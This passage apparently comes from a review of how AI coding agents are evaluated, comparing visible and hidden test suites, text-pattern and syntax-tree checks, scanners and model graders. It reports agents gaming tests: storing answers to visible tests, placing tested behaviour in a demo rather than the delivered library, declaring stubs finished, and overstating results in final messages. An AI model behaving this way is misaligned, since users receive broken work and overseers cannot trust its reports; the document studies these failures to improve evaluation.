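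The level of a visible score is less reliable than the ranking, especially for software. One software attempt in seven passed every visible check and scored zero on the hidden workloads. Agents overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points on average. In a follow-up on two tasks, Cole and colleagues gave agents another hour and told some of them to check each change against the visible cases. Those given this instruction kept their original version more often than agents given a neutral one, but did no better.

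### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark built around the difference between an agent's scores on visible and hidden tests. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference implementation) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). The agent receives a specification and a visible suite averaging 59 tests. The benchmark then grades the result with a hidden suite averaging 93 tests. The reference implementation passes both suites.

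The visible tests exercise single features and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, one visible test may join two tables and another may sort rows into groups. A hidden test may join two tables, group the result by a column from one of them and keep only the groups with a high enough total. For a program *c*, Zhao and colleagues define the gap as

Δ(*c*) = *s*_visible(*c*) − *s*_hidden(*c*),

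where each *s* is the share of that suite's tests that the program passes. A program that passes 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, like one of the databases in the study, has a gap of 65 percentage points.

The agents, which included Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, ran in an outer loop that repeatedly prompted them for improvements. All the models scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests differed widely. Weaker models tended to have larger gaps between the two scores, and extra rounds of improvement did not reliably close them.

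The gap was also larger on larger tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that its 90th percentile, the value that nine out of ten runs do not exceed, grew by about 27 points (28 in the paper's abstract) for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference implementation. The fit is loose, with length accounting for about a fifth of the variation (*R*² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines.

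In one run, an agent had to write a compiler for the C programming language. At one stage it had a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another version only looked up stored answers for the visible tests, and it passed 97% of those and none of the hidden tests. The outer loop selected the lookup version because its visible score was higher.

### Whether the gap measures "reward hacking"

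Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. They argue that the hidden tests add no requirements beyond the specification, so a program that meets the specification passes both suites, and a positive gap shows that the agent gamed the visible one. If the tests are sound, a program with a positive gap must be defective. But the gap doesn't prove that the agent gamed the visible suite, because the hidden tests are also harder.

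A simple model shows the difficulty. Suppose that an agent never sees any tests, and that each feature of its program works in a fraction *q* of the situations in which a test might use it, independently of the others. A test of one feature passes with probability *q*, and a test that needs *k* features passes with probability *q*^*k*. The expected gap is then *q* − *q*^*k*:

| Each feature works in | Single-feature tests passed | Three-feature tests passed | Gap |
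|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of situations | 99% | 97% | 2 points |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 9 points |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 29 points |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

An honestly built but incomplete program has a gap, even though a program that does nothing has none. The gap also grows with system size if the tests for larger systems combine more features. At *q* = 95%, it rises from 9 points for tests that combine three features to 35 points for tests that combine ten.

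This model can't explain SpecBench's largest gaps, where nearly all the visible tests pass and most of the hidden ones fail. In those programs the features work separately but not together, which can also happen without any intention to game the tests. The database with the 65-point gap had separate code for each kind of query, and these pieces did not share information about the columns of joined tables. Zhao and colleagues found this kind of failure to be the most common and write that it is not deliberate, while deliberate exploits were rare.

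Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had used a different public test suite and had never used SpecBench. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Most of its failures were on programs that it should have rejected, such as one that defines the same variable twice. Such programs make up 61 of the 299 hidden tests, while the visible tests cover ordinary language features. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but never rejected an invalid one would therefore have a gap of 20 points. Zhao and colleagues count the result as reward hacking of the public suite used in development, which contains only valid programs. The developers may equally have concentrated on what that suite covered and neglected the rest. The gap might have been larger with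 a different hidden suite, since 150 of the 299 hidden tests come from the suite that the developers had used.

A third suite could separate the two effects. It would contain new single-feature tests that the agent had never seen. If *s*_fresh is the program's score on it, then

Δ = (*s*_visible − *s*_fresh) + (*s*_fresh − *s*_hidden).

The first bracket is the part of the gap that comes from fitting the program to the visible tests, and the second is the part that comes from combined features being harder. SpecBench has no such suite, so it measures only the sum of the two.

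In OWE-Bench, the gap averaged 10.6 points on the nine tasks whose hidden cases came from the same source as the visible ones, and it was at most 3.1 points on five of those nine. The gap was 21 to 24 points in the other two groups of tasks, where the visible cases came with their answers or differed from the hidden cases by design. The groups contain different tasks, so their gaps can't simply be subtracted, but the figures suggest that a large part of such gaps comes from differences between the suites.

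Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible suite. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. That task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth 9 points, so the improvement is about three tests. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Missing feedback thus explains some of the failures, but others persist because the agents find the combinations hard to build.

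### "Building to the Test"

The visible and hidden tests in SpecBench both examine behaviour, but an agent can pass every behavioural test and still fail to deliver what the customer ordered. *Building to the Test*, a June 2026 Microsoft study by Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, describes such a case.

The agents had to rebuild a data table, with sorting, row selection and resizable columns, in the web framework Angular. The original is part of Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components, and uses a different framework, React. The original's source code served as the specification. The agents had to deliver a library of reusable parts that other programmers could put into their own applications, and the instructions ruled out a single large demo.

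Ma and colleagues judged the result with 222 tests that operate a web browser and check what a user would see. The original passes all of them. A library does nothing visible until an application uses it, so the tests run on a demo application that is supposed to call the library.

The agent was GitHub's Copilot CLI, with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 as its model. Each model made three attempts under each of three conditions. In the first, it had no access to the tests. In the other two, it could run them any number of times but saw only their names and verdicts. The instructions for one of these two conditions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal", while those for the other omitted this warning and some further guidance.

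| Access to the tests | Scores with Claude Opus 4.7 | Scores with GPT-5.5 | Runs with tested behaviour outside the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165, 177, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Yes, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 6 |
| Yes, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 221, 222 | 5 of 6 |

Access to the tests raised the scores to 221 or 222 in eleven of the twelve runs. In the remaining run, the agent never used the tests and scored 161, within the range of the agents without access. The agents that used the tests also worked much longer. Claude's runs took 17 to 27 minutes without access and 65 to 221 minutes with it, and Claude called the tests 35 to 114 times per run when it had access.

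### The source audit and the empty functions

Ma and colleagues then examined where the tested behaviour was. They chose four parts of the table that have to remember something: row selection, sorting, column widths and keyboard navigation. For each part they looked for library code that stores and changes the relevant information, such as the current width of a column. They then counted the places where the demo calls that code. There were three possible findings:

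- The demo uses the library.
- The library contains working code, but the demo ignores it and has its own copy.
- The library has no such code, and the behaviour exists only in the demo.

The twelve runs with access had 48 parts to classify. The demo had its own copy of 12 of them, and another 8 were missing from the library. These 20 parts came from seven runs, five with GPT-5.5 and two with Claude. One GPT-5.5 run produced no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines, yet it passed 221 tests. In its final message, the model described the result as a set of standalone parts.

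Reading source code can mislead, so the researchers checked the audit by experiment. They replaced a library function with an empty one and reran the relevant tests. The tests should fail if the demo depends on the function, but the results should stay the same if the demo has its own copy.

The results agreed with the audit. In one Claude run, the demo used the library to resize columns, and emptying that function reduced the number of passing tests from all 29 to 17. In a GPT-5.5 run with the same perfect score for resizing, emptying the library's function did not change the test results. The same was true for all 12 duplicated parts. The researchers tried only three parts that the demos used, and tests failed in all three cases.

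An empty function is a crude mutant, which a good test suite should normally detect. These suites could not, because their tests never ran the library code. Their results were correct for the demo, but a programmer who installed the library would have found sorting or selection missing, or would have relied on code that no browser test had run.

Access also seems to have displaced other work. Without access, Claude wrote 10 or 11 files of its own tests in each run and prepared the library for publication, but it did neither in its six runs with access. During one run, GPT-5.5 wrote a note saying it planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", where the harness is the software that runs the tests.

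### How far the result can be generalised

Ma and colleagues attribute the misplaced behaviour to the agents' use of the tests. But access to the tests also gave the agents a reason to build a demo, because the tests cannot run without one. According to the paper, none of the six agents without access delivered a demo, although one agent's final message describes a demo application. To score these six libraries, the researchers wrote their own small applications that call the library. An agent that built no demo could hardly misplace behaviour in one, so the zero in the table's first row is partly a result of the method. One of these libraries lacked code for arrow-key navigation, but the audit records no problem there.

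The missing parts are better evidence than the duplicated ones. All six libraries from agents without access contained working code for selection, sorting and column widths. Three libraries from agents with access lacked at least one of these, and all three came from the condition without the warning. A fairer test of the explanation would be to ask every agent for a demo and show the test results to only half of them.

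The study covers one task and two agents (the same product with different models), with three runs for each combination. The researchers present it as proof that the problem can occur and leave open how common it is. The problem may be less common where the tests call the delivered code directly, as they do for a command-line program.

### Hidden splits and what they cost

The usual safeguard is to hide part of the test suite from the builder. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, Rehan (2026) applies this to the prompts that control AI agents, such as customer-support assistants. One agent writes tests from a specification. A second agent edits the prompt until it passes the visible tests, and the hidden tests then measure whether the prompt also works in other cases.

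The visible tests make up 40 to 70% of the suite. For each branch of the specification, the basic case is visible, while the hidden tests rephrase the request, change one condition or try a value at a limit. For the note service, the deletion test might be visible, while a version of it with 150 notes is hidden. The hidden tests are in separate storage, and the prompt-writing agent's environment never connects to it. The agent can read the visible tests but not change them, and the hidden tests run in another environment after it has finished.

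Rehan tried the method on four specifications, each in an original and a revised version, three times per version. The agent got all the visible tests to pass in 11 of 12 runs for the original versions and 7 of 12 for the revised ones. In these successful runs, the prompts passed 97% of the hidden tests for the original versions and 78% for the revised ones. These runs all scored 100% on the visible tests by definition, so only the hidden tests showed that the revised prompts were worse. The same test-writing agent wrote both sets of tests, so both may contain the same mistakes.

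The whole process cost about $2.30 on average for an original version and $2.80 for a revised one, and took 30 to 60 minutes. This includes writing both sets of tests, improving the prompt and checking the visible suite with mutants. Rehan gives no separate figure for the hidden tests, but they made up about half of the suite. He also did not run the method without them, so the study doesn't show whether splitting the tests improved the prompts.

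Hiding tests also deprives the agent of guidance that might have led to better software. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) found that hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered the agents' scores on ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored those scores and prevented some, but not all, forms of cheating.

When a hidden test fails in commercial use, Rehan's method moves it to the visible set and has the agent revise the prompt. This is a sensible way to address a known fault, but the test can no longer serve as independent evidence. Someone has to write a new hidden test, preferably for the same requirement with a different input.

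## Searching source code for signs of a feature

Visible and hidden tests show what a program does, but an evaluator using a regex feature check has to infer from text in the source code that a feature works.

### From a match to a working feature

The inference holds only if the matching text is part of the code, that code runs when the feature is needed, and it does what the specification requires. For the note service's limit of five log-in attempts a minute, the inference can fail on each of these conditions. In the following fragments of four Python programs, `...` stands for the rest of a function. A line that starts with `@` modifies the function below it, and `@app.post("/login")` makes that function answer log-in requests.

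```python
# Program A
# TODO: add @limiter.limit("5 per minute")
@app.post("/login")
def login(): ...

# Program B
@limiter.limit("5 per minute")
def old_login(): ...

@app.post("/login")
def login(): ...

# Program C
@app.post("/login")
@limiter.limit("5 per minute")
def login(): ...

# Program D
@app.post("/login")
@throttle(attempts=5, seconds=60)
def login(): ...
```

The evaluator's pattern, `limit\("5\s*(/|per)\s*minute"\)`, matches programs A, B and C:

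- In A the match is in a comment about rate limiting, which Python ignores.
- In B the limiter belongs to an old function that nothing calls, and the function that handles log-ins has no limit.
- In C the limiter runs, but suppose that the server runs four copies of the program and each copy keeps its own count. The real threshold is then up to 20 attempts a minute. A looser pattern without the number would also accept `limit("50 per minute")`.

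Program D limits log-ins correctly, but the pattern misses it because the limiter is called "throttle". The pattern would even miss `limit('5 per minute')`, although single and double quotation marks mean the same in Python.

The uncertainty compounds across the three steps. If 90% of matches are in real code, 90% of that code runs when it should, and 90% of the code that runs is correct, only 73% of matches (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) indicate a working feature.

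Adding "throttle" to the pattern would catch program D, but every added word also brings accidental matches. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched a month of GitHub discussions and proposed changes for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection, text that tries to give an AI agent unauthorised instructions. After some filtering, 123 matches remained, and 116 of them were false alarms. These included 53 matches on ordinary English such as "new instructions", 29 security reports or discussions that quoted attacks, and 12 tests of software that blocks or detects attacks. The study did not search source code, but programs also contain comments, documentation and tests that mention a feature without providing it.

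Coding agents produce such misleading text themselves. Shafique and colleagues saw agents declare a feature complete after writing only part of it or a stub, a placeholder that has the right name but does little or nothing. A search for the name would find the stub even though the feature is unfinished.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the right line is present and runs but has no effect. The task was to change a default in Django's settings file to `FILE_UPLOAD_PERMISSIONS = 0o644`. One agent inserted this line near the top of the file but left the old line further down, which sets the value back to `None`.

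### Patterns compared with human judgment

*Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?*, published in August 2026, provides the main measurement of how often such searches err on AI-written code. Its author works for Vanta, which sells compliance software, and so has a commercial interest in concluding that simple text searches are inadequate. The programs, patterns and scores are public, so other researchers can check them.

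The study concerns SOC 2, a standard that auditors use to judge how well a company protects its customers' data. SOC 2 sets goals, such as restricting access, but doesn't prescribe technical measures. The study therefore used a checklist of 12 to 15 yes-or-no items for each of four programming tasks: a tool for cloud storage, a log-in service, a database configuration and a program that accepts uploads of personal data. One item requires the database to keep backups. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did each task twice, once with a sentence mentioning SOC 2 and once without it. This gave 16 programs and 216 judgments.

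A set of regular expressions for each checklist item scored the code, and so did a language model. The language model was not shown which model had written the code or how the regular expressions had scored it. The author, as the third rater, then checked results by hand.

| Rater | Items passed, out of 216 |
|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 157 |
| Blinded model grader | 172 |
| Human | 169 |

The patterns and the model grader disagreed on 27 items. The patterns were stricter on 21 of these and more lenient on 6, which accounts for the difference of 15 between their totals. They agreed on the other 189 items, or 87.5%, but some of this agreement is due to chance, because both passed most items. Two raters who passed 157 and 172 items independently of each other would agree on about 63.4% of them. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible:

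κ = (0.875 − 0.634) / (1 − 0.634) ≈ 0.658

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The grader was instructed to accept a correct value supplied through a variable and not to penalise code that defends against an attack. Patterns can't make either allowance, so some of the disagreement comes directly from these instructions.

The author also searched the 16 programs for four kinds of insecure code: public storage, weakly protected passwords, passwords written into the code, and personal data in logs. The patterns raised ten alarms, all of them false, and missed serious faults because these were not among the four kinds. After reading the code, the author added five kinds of fault to the search and found three faults in the same files, including a debugging page through which an attacker could run any code on the server.

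### Values that a text search cannot work out

Many of the errors occurred because the decisive value was not written out where the pattern searches for it. The examples below are simplified from programs in the study and use Terraform, a tool that creates servers and databases from configuration files.

One program sets the number of days for which a database keeps its backups:

```
variable "backup_retention_days" {
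  default = 30
}

backup_retention_period = var.backup_retention_days
```

The value is 30 days, which meets the requirement. But if a pattern requires a number after `backup_retention_period =`, the program fails the check because it has a variable name there. The original also rejected any value below 7. A programmer who makes a setting adjustable and protects it against bad values can therefore score lower than one who just writes a number.

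Another program contains a rule about which addresses may connect to the database:

```
condition = !contains(var.allowed_addresses, "0.0.0.0/0")
```

The text `0.0.0.0/0` stands for every address on the internet, and `!` means "not", so the rule blocks opening the database to everyone. The rule has to contain this value to block it, so the pattern matched and the check reported an open database. The check also flagged the program's README file, which describes the rule in prose. The configuration applied the value only in a setting for outgoing connections.

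The last example is a false pass. It concerns the final backup, or snapshot, that the system can make when someone deletes a database:

```
environment         = "dev"
is_prod             = (environment == "prod")
skip_final_snapshot = !is_prod
```

With the default environment, "dev", `is_prod` is false, so `skip_final_snapshot` is true and anyone who deletes the database loses the data. The pattern would have matched `skip_final_snapshot = true`, but that text appears nowhere in the code, so the program passed. The seriousness of this defect is debatable, because production databases do keep a final snapshot and the model had documented the behaviour. The author counts it as a defect because the default settings discard the data.

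A well-designed program may also not need the text that a check searches for. One checklist item searched for a function that cleans up the names of uploaded files, since a malicious name can make a program write to the wrong folder. Some programs didn't need this function because they stored each file under a random name they generated, but they failed the item. Another program's folder included a copy of third-party libraries, and the libraries' code set off four alarms.

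### Why the false-pass rate is unknown

The author checked all 59 items that the patterns had failed and every alarm, but rechecked only the 6 of 157 passes that the model grader disagreed with.

The human total is 12 higher than the patterns' total, so at least 12 of the 59 fails, or about 20%, were wrong. No similar estimate is possible for the passes, because nobody rechecked 151 of them. If the patterns and the model grader both wrongly passed an item, the human total includes the same mistake. The patterns never gave a program a higher score than the human did, largely because the human could lower the score on only six items.

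The snapshot defect shows that the gap matters. It comes from a later group of eight programs by Claude Opus 5, which are not part of the 216 judgments. The author did recheck the passes in this group, and found the defect only by doing so. The study therefore shows that false passes occur, but not whether they are rarer than false fails. Its patterns were deliberately simple, and the author did not test commercial scanners, which may do better.

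### Parsing the code

A more reliable method is to parse the code into a syntax tree, a structure that represents each function, call and value and how they fit together. Comments are not part of a Python syntax tree. This check looks for the function that handles the address `/login`, then for the word "limit" in the lines attached to that function:

```python
import ast

def login_has_limit(source):
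    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
        if isinstance(node, ast.FunctionDef):
            attached = [ast.unparse(d) for d in node.decorator_list]
            if any("/login" in line for line in attached):
                return any("limit" in line for line in attached)
    return False
```

The specification gives the service's addresses, so the check can rely on `/login` without guessing what the agent called the function. It corrects the verdicts on programs A and B:

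| Program | Does the limit work? | Text pattern | Syntax-tree check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: comment only | No | Pass | Fail |
| B: limiter never called | No | Pass | Fail |
| C: wrong threshold | No | Pass | Pass |
| D: limiter named "throttle" | Yes | Fail | Fail |

Programs C and D still get the wrong verdict. The tree shows that a limiter is attached to the function, but not how many copies of the program will run, and the check still depends on the word "limit".

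A check can sometimes look at a function's structure instead of its name. *Beyond Correctness* (Bob, 2026) describes a task from the evaluation suite of gptme, a coding agent. The agent has to separate a calculation from the code that reads a file, so that the calculation is easy to test. A search for `def compute_stats` would miss a function named `get_stats`, so the check instead looks for any function with a parameter called `rows`, `data`, `records` or `items`. This accepts more solutions but still depends on guessing parameter names, and a correct function whose parameter is called `table` would fail.

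An evaluator can test whether the matched code affects the program's behaviour by disabling it and rerunning a test. Ma and colleagues did this in the data-table study by emptying library functions.

### Resolving the values first

For configuration files, the evaluator can have the tool work out the values before checking them. Terraform's `terraform plan` command evaluates variables and conditions and lists the resulting settings. A check of this list would find a backup period of 30 days and `skip_final_snapshot` set to true, so it would judge both examples correctly.

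The result applies only to the inputs used for the plan. If the evaluator sets the environment to "prod", the snapshot setting becomes false and the program passes. A thorough check therefore needs a plan for every environment the customer will use. The method also doesn't detect faults outside the configuration. The three faults that the SOC 2 study found with its longer list were all in ordinary program code, including a download page that didn't require users to log in.

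### Linters and security scanners

Linters usually parse the code before they apply their rules. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a linter to test whether models follow instructions about how to write code. Its 30 instructions include keeping lines under a certain length and giving each function at most two branches. The checker runs Ruff, a Python linter with more than 800 rules, for 27 of them and uses syntax trees or regular expressions for the other three.

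Linters suit these instructions because the requirement concerns the code's form. A linter can check a 79-character line limit by counting characters, whether or not the line ever runs. Models often fail to follow such instructions. When a prompt contained five instructions, the best of 31 models, all from 2025 or earlier, followed all five in 47% of practical programming tasks. The benchmark tests separately whether the programs work.

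The paper gives no error rate for the checkers. Two of the researchers reviewed 500 of the instructions added to tasks, but only to confirm that they suited the task and did not contradict each other. In the published code, one instruction tells the model to use the error name `OSError` instead of its older aliases. The checker passes any program in which Ruff finds no alias, including one that handles no errors at all. Leading models scored between 92% and 100% on error-handling instructions, which Zhong and colleagues take as a sign that models follow such instructions reliably, but some of those passes may come from programs that have no error handling to check.

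Scanning for security flaws is harder, because whether code is vulnerable depends on what happens when it runs. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains that the scanner Semgrep applies rules that follow the code's syntax, while CodeQL also traces how data moves from one function to another. Tools that trace data still make errors, because they need lists of the places where dangerous data can enter and where it can do harm, and a fixed list doesn't fit every application.

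*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared both scanners with human judgment on 1,080 pieces of code written by GPT-4o. Each piece came from a task designed to provoke one vulnerability, and the reviewers looked only for that one. They found it in 39% of the pieces.

| Scanner | Vulnerable code that it flagged | Flags that were right |
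|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |

Semgrep's individual verdicts agreed with the reviewers' only 65% of the time, even though it classed 60% of the code as secure and they classed 61%. The totals were close because Semgrep's misses and false alarms were nearly equal in number. Likewise, the similar totals of the human and the model grader in the SOC 2 study don't prove that the two agreed item by item.

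Code that two scanners accept may still be vulnerable. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran the scanners Semgrep and Bandit on 1,355 Python files, and neither found a problem in 654 of them. A language model flagged 235 of these as possibly vulnerable, then wrote attacks and ran them in an isolated environment. The attacks fully or partly succeeded against 95 files, or 14.5% of the 654. The files came from collections of risky or deliberately vulnerable code, so the rate for ordinary software may be much lower. The 14.5% figure could also be too low for these collections, because the researchers attacked only the flagged files.

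### Project rules as checkers

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes SWE-CC, a benchmark that accounts for cases where there is nothing to check. It contains 823 rules from the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects. Claude Opus 5 extracted the rules and wrote a short program, or checker, for each. A checker first looks for anything the rule applies to, such as a new commit (a saved set of changes). If it finds nothing, it returns "inapplicable", which doesn't count as a pass. If evidence is missing, for instance because a file doesn't parse, the checker gives no verdict. It judges only code the agent is responsible for, which avoids alarms about other people's libraries.

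Of the 823 checkers, 294 are exact and 529 are approximate. An exact checker can decide its rule directly, while an approximate one looks for a sign that usually goes with the required property:

| Rule | Sign that the checker looks for | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Django: write commit titles in the past tense. | The first verb ends in "-ed" or is in a list of 118 irregular forms. | Past forms missing from the list |
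| Astropy: write "astropy" for the software and "Astropy" for the project. | Either spelling | A correct spelling used with the wrong meaning |
| scikit-learn: base every estimator, a component that learns from data, on a certain class. | A new class has a method called `fit`. | Other classes with a `fit` method |
| Matplotlib: give code copied from elsewhere a compatible licence. | A new file is in the folder `extern/`. | Copied code in another folder |

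Such approximations can be very accurate. Dang and colleagues compared the past-tense checker with a reader's judgment on 3,661 commit titles, and the two agreed on 99.6%. Nearly all the errors came from titles that begin with "Fixed" and a ticket number but continue with a verb in the wrong form.

For a broader estimate, two software engineers who had written none of the checkers reviewed 150 of them without seeing each other's verdicts. They agreed on 94% of the checkers and, after adjustment for project size, accepted 87.2% on average. The most common fault was applying a rule to too many cases. Dang and colleagues did not remove or correct the rejected checkers.

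About one checker in eight is therefore faulty by this standard. This doesn't measure the share of wrong verdicts, because a faulty checker may be right about most programs and a sound approximation is sometimes wrong. Using only the exact checkers changed the agents' compliance rates by at most 4.7 percentage points, though it changed the ranking of some models.

### A model that reads the change

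A language model can recognise that `throttle` limits log-ins, or that a rule containing `0.0.0.0/0` forbids it. Gerek and colleagues tested how well a model can judge a patch without running it. An agent first explores the project as it was before the change and writes a rubric, a list of about ten criteria with weights from 1 to 3. A second model then reads the patch and marks each criterion as met or not. If *w*ᵢ is the weight of criterion *i*, and *s*ᵢ is 1 if the patch meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

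*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ.

A rubric costs about 25 cents and each judgment about half a cent.

The researchers compared the scores with test results for 7,291 patches from SWE-bench Verified. The passing patch scored higher than a failing patch for the same task about 83% of the time, with ties counted as half. The average score was 0.836 for passing patches and 0.513 for failing ones. But 17.9% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch, and 7.8% of the passing patches scored no higher than the average failing one. These two percentages are not exact error rates, because the method has no pass mark and some of the benchmark's tests are unfair.

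One patch scored 0.943 although Python could not import it. The task was to make part of Astropy, an astronomy library, accept another type of data. The patch added the requested code but left a syntax error in another function, the stray fragment `**kwargs):`. The fragment was in the text given to the model, but the criteria covered only the requested behaviour, the existing functions and the tests, so nothing directed the model to look for broken syntax. A syntax checker would have found the error immediately, without the project being installed.

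Unlike regular expressions, the model can also give different verdicts on the same code. In the Django task about upload permissions, four patches consisted of the same one-line change, but three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24. Scores were usually stable when the researchers repeated the judgments on 400 patches with the same rubrics. Writing a new rubric for the same task changed a patch's score more, by about 0.11 on average.

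### Where patterns are enough

A pattern is sufficient when the requirement concerns the text itself, such as a fixed name or format. SymPy asks contributors to keep the first line of a commit message to 71 characters or fewer, and a one-line pattern can check this exactly. Astropy requires test files to be named `test_*.py` or `*_test.py`. The specification must state the name or format, because otherwise the check may reject correct work, as the tests that required `get_annotation` did. If the name belongs to a function, the evaluator also needs to test its behaviour, since a stub would match the pattern.

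A script can also easily check whether the agent added a required file, such as the short description of each change that Astropy asks for under `docs/changes/`. This is enough if the specification states the location and only the file's existence matters. An empty file would pass, so any requirement about the contents needs a separate check.

A search can also enforce a ban on importing a certain library, if the evaluator searches only the agent's own code and ignores comments. Parsing the code is better, because Python allows several forms of import statement. Either method can miss a program that builds the library's name while it runs, or that uses another library that imports the banned one. A search is therefore adequate if the agent has no reason to evade the ban and the ban covers only direct use. For a stricter ban, the evaluator can remove the library from the test environment and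 run the suite. Any test that reaches the import will then fail, unless the program catches the error and continues without the library.

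## Matching text in a program's output

An evaluator can also run the program and search its output for a pattern, whether that output is a printed line, a server's reply or the text on a web page. Only code that runs can produce a match, so a comment or an unused function can no longer cause a false pass. But a correct program may still fail if its output is worded differently, and a wrong one may pass if its output happens to contain the right text.

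### Four ways to check one response

Suppose the specification of the note service says that a search returns the number of matching notes and their ids in the JSON data format, and that the ids may come in any order. In a test account, notes 7 and 12 mention lemons. A search for "lemons" returns this:

```
{"count": 2, "ids": [7, 12]}
```

A test author could check the response in any of these ways:

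```python
# Exact match
assert reply.text == '{"count": 2, "ids": [7, 12]}'

# Substring
assert '"count": 2' in reply.text

# Regex
pattern = r'"count"\s*:\s*2\s*,\s*"ids"\s*:\s*\[\s*7\s*,\s*12\s*\]'
assert re.search(pattern, reply.text)

# Structured comparison
data = json.loads(reply.text)
assert data["count"] == 2
assert sorted(data["ids"]) == [7, 12]
```

The regex describes the same text as the exact match but allows any number of blanks between the parts. The structured comparison first parses the reply, which turns the text into numbers and lists, and then compares the values. It sorts the ids so that their order doesn't matter. All four checks accept the response above, but they disagree about others:

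| Response | Correct? | Exact | Substring | Regex | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `{"count":2,"ids":[7,12]}` | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| `{"ids": [12, 7], "count": 2}` | Yes | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| `{"count": 20, "ids": [1, 2, 3, …]}` | No, it lists every note | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| `DEBUG {"count": 2, "ids": [7, 12]}` | No, it isn't valid JSON | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
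| `{"count": 2, "ids": [7, 12], "deleted": ["quokka"]}` | No, it reveals a deleted note | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The substring check accepts a count of 20 because `"count": 20` begins with `"count": 2`. Short search texts are prone to such false matches, so the ProgramBench linter of Yang and colleagues flags them. A program that expects JSON could not parse the fourth response because of the word "DEBUG", but the substring and regex checks ignore any text around the match.

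Only the exact match catches the leaked note in the last row. The structured comparison checks two fields and ignores the third. The test author could require the reply to have no other fields, but the test would then reject harmless additions even if the specification permits them.

### Allowing for harmless differences

Much of the experience with these methods comes from benchmarks for web agents, which carry out tasks on websites and report an answer. *WebArena* (2023) used both exact matching and a check that the answer includes certain text. *WebChoreArena* (2025) kept both, along with a third method in which a language model decides whether two answers mean the same thing.

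Graders can avoid many false failures by normalising the texts, which means converting them to a common form before comparing them. *TimeWarp* (2026), another web benchmark, removes differences in capitalisation, accents, whitespace and surrounding punctuation. It also matches whole words only, so "10" does not match "100", and it converts number words such as "thirteen" to numbers.

Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026), in *PerfArena*, similarly test programs that language models wrote in seven programming languages. For one set of problems, they compare each program's output with that of a reference program. They ignore differences in spacing and capitalization in text, and they allow a difference of up to 0.000001 in two numerical problems. For one problem that produces a picture, they accept up to 16 differing bytes because languages round numbers slightly differently.

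A numeric check without a tolerance can reject an answer for having too few decimal places. Anthropic describes a grader for the benchmark CORE-Bench that penalised "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the agent a less restrictive set-up. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the increase came from fixing the number comparison.

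Normalising is safe only if the specification allows the differences it removes. If a program is supposed to convert text to capitals, a comparison that ignores case will accept a program that leaves the text unchanged. Ignoring spaces would be just as unsafe in the SWE-Bench Pro task about tables of contents, because its prompt prescribes the spacing.

*WebArena Verified*, a 2025 revision of WebArena, replaced substring matching with structured comparison and had agents answer in JSON. In an example from ServiceNow's documentation, a task asks for the number of orders in each month from January to May, and an agent labels the months "Jan", "Feb", "March", "April" and "May". The grader converts these labels to full month names in lower case and the counts to numbers, and all five pairs then match the expected ones.

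The revision reduced false fails by about 11% for the one agent tested. The new comparison may account for only part of this, because the researchers also corrected expected answers and clarified instructions. The new comparison can also prevent false passes. For some tasks that ask for information, the old check accepted an agent that only opened the right page, while the new one also requires the agent to report that it retrieved data.

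### Correct answers recorded as failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop programs. Of the 23 failures from WebArena, five were correct answers that string matching had rejected. In one of them, five of a forum's ten most popular posts about books recommended a single book, and the agent had correctly listed those five posts.

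| Benchmark | What its checks examine | Failures reviewed | Correct behaviour rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Answers, web addresses and page contents | 23 | 5 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 |
| WorkArena | Fields in business records | 24 | 0 |
| OSWorld | The final state of files and programs | 57 | 8 |
| AssistantBench | Answers to questions about the live web | 23 | 0 |

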